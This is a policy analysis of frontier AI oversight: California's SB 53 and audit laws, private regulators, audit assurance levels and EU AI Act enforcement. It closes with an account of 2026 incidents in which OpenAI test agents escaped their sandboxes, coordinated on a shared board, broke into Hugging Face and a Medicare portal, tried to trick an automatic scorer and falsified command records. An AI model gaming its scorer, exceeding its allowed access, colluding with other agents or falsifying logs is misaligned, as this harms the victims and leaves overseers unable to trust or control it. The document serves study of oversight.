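A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. The attorney general can compare what the company promised with what it did, and a court can check the comparison. Procedure is the easiest thing to judge, and outsiders can readily understand the rule. But no official has to decide whether the framework would keep anyone safe. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) found no ban on deploying dangerous models, no requirement for independent audits and no dedicated regulator. It rated the law "vague" on safety, accountability and governance.

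A company breaks California's disclosure law if it promises that outside experts will spend three months testing whether each new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, then releases a model after only two months of testing. A second company probably complies if it promises to "take biological risks into account", glances at some results and releases a more dangerous model. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to promise as little as possible.

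Publicity discourages weak plans, because rivals, customers and journalists can read them, and a company that weakens a good plan has to explain why. The effect depends on how well readers can tell a good plan from a bad one, which even MIRI's reviewers found hard in 2023.

One clause of the law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, so a court might have to decide whether a safety claim is true. But the clause exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A company that knew its model was dangerous and denied it would be liable. MIRI worries at least as much about a company that sincerely believed its model was safe when nobody knew how to find out, and that company probably would not be liable.

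The state may also struggle to notice a breach. In a November 2025 critique, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement has to start from press reports, whistleblower tips or the attorney general's own suspicions. The critique also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

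Members of the public can check even less. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, and companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information on incidents. Outsiders can easily understand the rule that a company must keep to its plan, but they will find it hard to tell whether officials respond sensibly to the reports they receive.

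On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation he proves, among other remedies. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI has responded that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

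If the nuisance claim goes to trial, a judge with no technical staff may have to weigh the possible harm from OpenAI's tests against their value to society. That is much closer to judging safety than anything SB 53 requires officials to do.

### The Carnegie assessment

The idea behind SB 53 came from a group of experts that Newsom convened after vetoing the earlier bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called it "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace a year after the law passed, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) assess how to carry it out. They explain that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management because companies have much of the relevant expertise. The companies disclose the evidence behind their practices, and government bodies check what they claim.

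Carnegie's assessment of SB 53 is broadly favourable. It calls the law a critical first step and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. It mainly argues that a disclosure law can partly resolve the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, because it produces evidence that legislators can use to write stricter rules. Carnegie thinks this has become more urgent because models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases.

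A year after the law passed, California still had to settle which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. The level of detail required largely determines whether a company can get away with a vague promise. Ziosi and colleagues also recommend that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The first two recommendations suggest that the state has so far trusted companies' claims more than it has checked them.

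Scott Singer, the assessment's lead writer, and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, another of its writers, were sympathetic to SB 53 from the start. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a commentary they wrote together, had already described the law as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. Their sympathy for the law makes their admission that verification needs more work somewhat more persuasive.

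The state can hire people who understand frontier AI, but it has to compete for them with the companies it oversees. Three contributors to the assessment are a small example. Michael Chen, one of the writers, joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, after finishing his work on the assessment. Another writer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, went to OpenAI.

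### Buying expertise from private regulators

If a government can't hire enough experts, it could let private firms employ them and supervise the firms. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, first proposed this for AI in 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), the latest version of their proposal, identifies two problems with existing regulation. The first is a "technical deficit", which means that legislatures can't turn their aims into technical requirements quickly enough. The usual remedy is to let industry write the standards, but this creates a "democratic deficit", because officials accountable to voters should decide questions such as how much danger to accept in exchange for innovation.

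Under their solution, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low number of accidents involving self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show they achieve the outcome. Companies must buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator of their choice. The private regulator decides how to reach the target, perhaps with written rules and penalties or with software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. The government audits the private regulators to check that they achieve the outcomes, and can set rules to keep them honest.

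Private regulators would do more than check a company's paperwork, because they would compete to invent better tools for overseeing AI. Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is unlikely to build such tools. AISI is a partial counterexample because it builds its own cyber ranges and simulations, but most governments have nothing like it.

The scheme works best when officials can count the outcome. If one private regulator's banks approve 10 fraudulent payments in every 10,000 and another's approve 100, the licensing office can soon tell which regulator is better. Catastrophes are too rare to compare regulators this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful regulator's clients have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless regulator's clients have a 1 in 100 chance. The careful regulator then has a 99% chance of a clean record after ten years, and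 the careless one has a 90% chance. If an official initially thinks a regulator is equally likely to be careful or careless, ten clean years should make her only about 52% confident that it is careful.

Officials could instead count smaller failures, such as agents that leave their test environments, and reward the private regulators whose clients have fewer. One company has had more than 80 losses of control, so officials would have enough failures to count. But the count would be another surrogate endpoint, and officials could not check whether it predicted catastrophes. Companies might also stop looking for failures that could hurt their private regulator's score. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances.

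### What an auditor would need to see

A private auditor has a narrower job than a private regulator. Brundage and colleagues' proposal for frontier auditing would have auditors verify a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The comparison with best practice goes further than SB 53, because a company that followed a weak plan perfectly could still get a bad report. Auditors would also choose their own tests instead of just confirming the results of tests the company picked.

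The confidence an audit can give depends on access, which increases across the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Properties of a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements | Risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
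| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | The same risks, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The deepest access and the fewest assumptions | That the company has not significantly deceived the auditor | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level, the auditor might need to interview staff and examine a model's internals, its training process, and the company's governance records and allocation of computing power. Some auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under strict non-disclosure agreements. An audit would expire when its assumptions stopped holding, because developers constantly change their models and the surrounding software. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days.

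Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they could gain from a rule that made audits compulsory. They are also best placed to know what audits can't do, which makes their caution about the top two levels more credible. Even AAL-4 would only establish that a company was telling the truth as it understood it. If the company was honestly wrong about its model's goals, an auditor could correctly conclude that it was honest and still be wrong about the model.

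### The audit laws of 2026

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. Under the first, AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor may not take on a job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not review its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who held material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the client within the previous 12 months. It must describe the limits of each audit in its report and keep the records for at least ten years.

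The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier. Auditors who demonstrate enough expertise can become "independent verification organisations". The original deadline for setting up the system was 1 January 2028, but nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought it forward by executive order. The agency must now publish its criteria for choosing these organisations by 1 May 2027 and open the register of auditors during 2027.

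Neither law requires developers to commission an audit, but SB 813 gives them a reason to want one. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), under an earlier version the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. In a lawsuit over injury or damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. That was close to a regulatory market, except that certification would have been voluntary. Legislators later dropped both the certification and the presumption.

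CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups Illinois's law, SB 315, with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as measures that rely on developers publishing and implementing safety frameworks. A company that operates in all three states will therefore face broadly similar duties. This makes compliance easier, but a weakness in the shared approach could appear in all three laws.

California may soon adopt stricter laws. In November, a group of experts that included Hadfield helped the state draw up recommendations. The state would set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies, and would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). Licensed auditors would turn the standards into test procedures and give officials their unredacted findings, according to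 UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Companies would have 48 hours to report critical incidents, instead of 15 days.

Officials could also order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, though the developer could challenge the order in court. The state would therefore bear the burden of proof in an emergency, but the baseline standards could place it on developers the rest of the time, depending on how legislators wrote them.

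None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin argues that measures to slow the automation of AI research must be in place within three to nine months, because AI systems might begin to do nearly all the work of building their successors as early as next summer. That forecast is aggressive, but even someone who expects this automation to take three times as long should worry about a registration rule that doesn't bind auditors until 2029.

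### Who pays, and who judges the auditors?

Under the existing laws, companies choose and pay their auditors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has warned that these contracts can create a conflict of interest (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026)). Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run a model from the same family as one that took part (The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026)). METR still published an unflattering report,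 so the credits did not obviously corrupt its work. But an auditor is not very independent if it needs the company's permission, money and model to do its work.

Letting companies choose their auditors can make approval less reliable even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors each run a version of the earlier invented test, which catches 90% of unsafe systems. Their errors are independent, and a developer can keep trying until one of them passes its system. An unsafe system then has a 1 − 0.9⁵ chance of passing, or about 41%. If 20 in every 100 systems are unsafe, the share of approved systems that are unsafe rises from 2.6% to about 9.3%. If all five auditors had to pass the system, the independence of their errors would make approval much safer.

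Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to prevent this kind of shopping, public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and other ways of paying for audits. One of the November recommendations is that California consider having officials assign auditors to companies, which would remove most of the incentive to please the client. A levy on developers could still fund the audits, as long as auditors didn't lose income by reporting bad news.

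The state would then need to know which auditors were competent. SB 813 already raises this problem, since applicants must show that they can identify the metrics and methods for assessing a model's risks, and even an official who doesn't know how to measure those risks has to judge whether they can. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies. Such a body could check whether an auditor had the access it claimed, ran the tests it described and reported the results accurately. It could also set practical exams in which applicants look for flaws that examiners have planted in models.

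An exam like this would be a better way to judge auditors than relying on their reputations or qualifications. It would also help separate good capability testers from bad ones, because the examiners would know the right answer. It would help less with hidden objectives that arise by accident, because the examiners could not include those in the exam unless they already knew how to recognise them.

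So private auditing does a lot to ease the shortage of skilled people, but it does very little to provide the missing way to measure safety. Like AISI, a private firm can't use clean test results to prove that a model will behave well, and paying the firm more will help only if the money produces a new scientific method. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will encourage firms to invent one. It might, but firms compete to satisfy whoever awards the licence, and an official who can't tell a method that works from one that only looks rigorous may reward the cheaper of the two.

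### Objections that would count against any law

*For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025), published by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), defends imperfect laws against Ball and other critics of SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. Between them, the critics complained that words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were vague, that state governments had too few resources to enforce such technical rules, and that there might not be enough independent auditors. Salib replies that most of these criticisms would apply to any law, though he doesn't call them wrong. Every statute contains some broad terms, and every regulator has to choose which cases to pursue with the money it has.

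Broad terms can help when nobody yet knows the best precautions. A law that required one specific test might become useless when developers changed their methods, while a duty to act reasonably can become stricter as knowledge improves. Salib also asks critics to compare a bill with the available alternatives, which in June 2025 were probably a worse law or no law. He is sceptical of AI regulation in general, which makes his support for these two bills somewhat stronger evidence in their favour.

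His argument works well against people who would reject SB 53 because its framework requirements are loose or the attorney general's office is small. But resources matter more for some laws than for others. A restaurant inspector with half the budget visits half as many kitchens, but each inspection still detects problems such as rats. An AI auditor with half the budget may be unable to run the most informative tests, and even one with ten times the budget could not certify that a frontier model had no hidden objectives.

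Food hygiene rules, for example, don't have that last problem, because science can detect spoiled meat. Salib's reply therefore doesn't answer MIRI's main argument. SB 53 is compatible with that argument, though, because it doesn't require any official to certify that a model is aligned. Soares described model evaluations as "at least harmless", and he could say much the same of a duty to publish plans and report accidents. The danger is that people will treat an audit as proof of more than the auditor checked. Under SB 813, developers can present their audits in court, where a judge or jury will have to decide how strongly a clean report on a company's procedures suggests that its model is safe.

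## The European Union's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union has stronger powers than AISI or California. Its AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces through its AI Office. The duties on providers, the companies that put models on the market, began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines. A provider still doesn't need the Commission's consent to release a model, so this is not approval regulation.

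### The duties and the Code of Practice

Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, evaluate and secure the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The law therefore covers loss of control, the danger that most worries MIRI.

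A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed, as the journalist Joana Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Under *Article 55* of the Act, a provider of a systemic-risk model that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

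An EU official may have to decide whether Meta's alternative to the Code is adequate. That comes much closer to judging safety than enforcing California's SB 53, which holds a company to a plan it wrote itself and doesn't require any official to decide whether the plan is good.

### What the Commission can demand

In July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out how the Commission will evaluate models. The Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights and all the access the provider's own employees have. Evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while they use it. They can also make the provider switch off logging of their work, which should make it harder for a company to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

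The Commission's evaluators could look for evidence inside a model instead of relying on its behaviour. On paper, this largely answers Seth and Sankarapu's complaint in May that evaluators had too little access to check every safety claim.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model only if the provider's answers are not enough to assess compliance, or if the office wants to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can also block a model before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence that, at first sight, the provider has broken the Act.

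The Commission bears the burden of proof in an emergency, though the standard is low. A provider might carry out every required test, report everything and still release a model that nobody understands. The Commission could argue that the provider had failed in its duty to reduce systemic risks, but no court has ruled on that argument.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

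| Power | What officials must judge | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Whether the answers are complete and true | More than 30 companies in August, then further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evaluate a model | What the model can do and how it might behave | None announced |
| Block a model urgently | Whether there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | None announced |
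| Impose a fine | Whether the provider broke a duty | None announced |

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file. This process is far easier for the company and the courts to follow than the American export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The public will see less, because the Commission must protect business secrets.

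### Four months of questions

Until August, the AI Office depended on companies' goodwill, much as AISI does. In March, one of its officials said that larger providers had hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). In May, a Commission spokesman said that OpenAI had offered access to a model, but that talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage (KFGO).

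The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. An official can easily see whether a summary exists, so many of these first requests concerned the easiest kind of claim to judge.

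The harder questions concerned agents that had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and attacked other organisations. Both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, officials said, according to Foo (2026). The Commission asked both companies for more information in October and again on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected Europe and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

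Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained the November questions to journalists in Lisbon. She said the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

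The Commission and the companies may also disagree about whether the Act applies. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On this reading, the Act would apply to a model in testing only after the company had failed to contain it, which is too late if an AI can cause irreversible harm before release.

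People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, even though the Act exempts some research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). They expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

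AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. The Commission can demand much deeper access, but it had not announced any evaluation four months after gaining that power. An office preparing a case that may end in court has good reason to ask questions first, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean its staff are incompetent. Still, the contrast suggests that legal powers and testing skill can develop separately.

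Political pressure may also slow the Commission. In July, after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of several groups urging active enforcement, told Joana Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

### Who would do the testing?

The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Virkkunen had earlier said that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). By comparison, AISI has more than 100 technical staff. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote that another 38 people were already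 joining the AI Office, but the Commission had only proposed these posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

The office also has help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June for two-year terms (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is a member. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, and it can send a formal alert that leads to an evaluation. The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise it on testing.

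The Commission can hire independent evaluators through an open call or appoint panel members directly. This avoids the problem in California, where companies choose and pay their own auditors. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a provider, or has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Applying these criteria strictly could exclude some of the people who know frontier models best, because they learned by working with the companies.

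The Commission doesn't want to rely entirely on what providers tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that by September it was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models. According to Virkkunen, the Act also requires providers of very capable models to have external experts test those models. In its August requests, the Commission asked providers how they do this.

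National authorities enforce other parts of the Act, and some have much less expertise. Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, write that these authorities have "limited to no technical expertise in AI assessment depending on the country". Their study concerns regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which an authority supervises a company while it develops an AI system. Sandboxes fall under a different part of the Act from the duties on general-purpose models, so the finding is weak evidence about the AI Office. The researchers also relied on their own experience of assessing AI systems for industry, not a survey of authorities, and they were designing a tool to fill the gap.

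The study gives an example of why a test result needs interpretation. A system that detects objects with 99% accuracy might be good enough for a security camera but would be unacceptable for spotting pedestrians from a self-driving car. An official with full access to the test data would still have to know what the system was for and which errors mattered.

### The 10²⁵ threshold

The heavier duties depend mainly on a compute threshold. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, or piece of text. A hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters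 and the same data, training would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceed it.

Anyone with the training records can check this sum, but the Commission normally gets the figures from the provider. An open letter that Uuk summarises objects that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify compute use and test results.

Even an accurate training-compute figure is only a proxy for danger. The research organisation Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was later and generally more capable. Both were probably above 10²⁵, so the Act would have covered both, but a threshold set between them would have covered only GPT-4.5. The figure also excludes the compute a finished model uses to answer a question, although AISI found that using more of it can change what a model can do.

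A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 5 × 10²⁴ in three years, half the Act's threshold, and be just as dangerous. Developers with larger budgets might also train fairly ordinary models that exceed the threshold. Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, calls the threshold "initial" and says it should change with the technology. The Commission can amend it, but lowering it would cover more models that are harmless, and raising it would miss more that are dangerous.

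The Act therefore allows exceptions to the threshold in both directions. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under Article 52, the provider can then argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The criteria for doing so, set out in Annex XIII, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the model's types of input and output.

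The compute threshold is a sensible use of a crude measure because it only decides who has to make the case. A provider above the threshold must argue for an exception, and the Commission must justify designating a model below it. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would use compute limits to forbid training. But to decide on exceptions, officials have to make the kind of judgment that the threshold was supposed to spare them. The Commission also has to find out about a model before it can designate it, and providers below the threshold have no general duty to notify it. It could not designate the small drug-discovery model that produced designs for nerve agents, because this power covers only general-purpose models.

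### Does access make up for a lack of expertise?

Virkkunen complained in Lisbon mainly about missing information, much of which the Commission can get through binding requests. The requests may even produce information that a company doesn't yet have. To say how often its agents escaped, a company has to search its records, as Anthropic did when it scanned its stored transcripts. The Commission still needs people who can judge whether the search was thorough, because a company's list of incidents doesn't show that.

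The Commission's evaluators could gain expertise by running the same test on models from several rival companies, with access to the internals of each. No single company can do that. The FDA became more expert partly because the law gave it data from every applicant. The AI Office therefore has good reason to start evaluating models soon, even before it suspects a serious breach. If it only collects written answers, its staff will learn mostly how companies describe their own tests.

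For some questions, though, a regulator can't hire experts because nobody has the expertise. A regulator with the same access as a provider's employees can learn what they know, but those employees can't yet rule out a hidden objective in a frontier model.

The EU's AI Act lets a general-purpose model stay on the European market without any official having certified that it is safe. The Commission can therefore leave an unsafe model in use without ever issuing a false certificate.

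## The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and who detected them

The European Commission has had to question OpenAI about its escaped agents, but two of the company's incidents now have a detailed public record. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and in July hundreds of the company's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Hugging Face

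In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off the safeguards that protect its public products, and the agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. Between 11 and 13 July, without OpenAI's knowledge, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, took credentials and copied four private code repositories.

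Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when its monitoring software, which uses AI to sort through security data, flagged it. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company blamed an autonomous AI system but did not know which model was behind it. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

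OpenAI discovered its role through a separate investigation. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity in its research systems. Staff linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

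There were warnings for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes an agent that tried to reach the internet on 8 May because it could not otherwise finish its task. Within days, agents were leaving notes for one another on a shared software service. Around 26 May, about 46 days before the attack, an internal team saw an agent using these notes and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

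On 27 June an alert led responders to the ExploitGym agents, but the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. They took it offline, rebuilt it and restarted cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the notes mattered.

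OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to act earlier. It also says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but designing a monitor to catch an attack is easier after studying the attack.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got around restrictions on the Medicare web portal and retrieved some non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

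OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review old agent runs. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

The warning came in an email to an address where the public can report security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of messages that a minister later tabled in parliament. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email nearly 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the impact low and took the portal offline. Australia's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. That day a minister's representative suggested briefing the institute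 on Monday because "we will get asked when they were advised".

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

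| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| First to detect the breach | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| OpenAI connected it to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of the breach | 16 July, from Hugging Face | Late September, from the prime minister |

The tabled messages show the Australian government's delays almost hour by hour, but little about what OpenAI did between 12 August and 10 September. The government was also reluctant at times to make information public. One official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that in November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its own rapid review but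 did not release the findings.

### What the outside investigators could learn

OpenAI invited outsiders to help investigate the Hugging Face attack. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI check key findings, while METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, examined how the agents behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

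Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. They had received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

This was enough to establish that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, not to steal the test's solutions, as early accounts had held. Many had tasks that nobody could have completed as intended, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit did not allow it. Hiding the solutions more carefully would therefore not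 have removed the main reason for the attack.

The figures also suggest that contact with other agents made attacks more likely. Only a few per cent of the agents attacked Hugging Face, but more than half of those on the board did. Agents already looking for ways to cheat were more likely to find the board, so contact may explain only part of the difference. Still, a regulator that tested each agent in isolation could easily have missed the behaviour.

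The investigators also tested whether their evidence was complete. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the limits of this set, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them a much broader one. They then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it, and concluded from this that they had most of the relevant activity. An inspector could use the same check without trusting the company's selection.

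But they were limited to seven questions agreed with OpenAI and a period that OpenAI set. Nearly all their transcripts dated from 7 to 13 July. They could not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too.

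They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their job. The public account of the warnings in May and June therefore relies mostly on OpenAI's own statements.

Another weakness was that the investigators relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, because many were millions of tokens long. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to that model. In one case the AI reviewer described an agent's malicious code change without clearly stating that it was deceptive.

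In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had also falsified the record by making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but could not rule out subtler uses. The agents mostly seemed to be trying to fool the scorer, and rarely people. Agents that were trying to deceive people would have been much harder to investigate.

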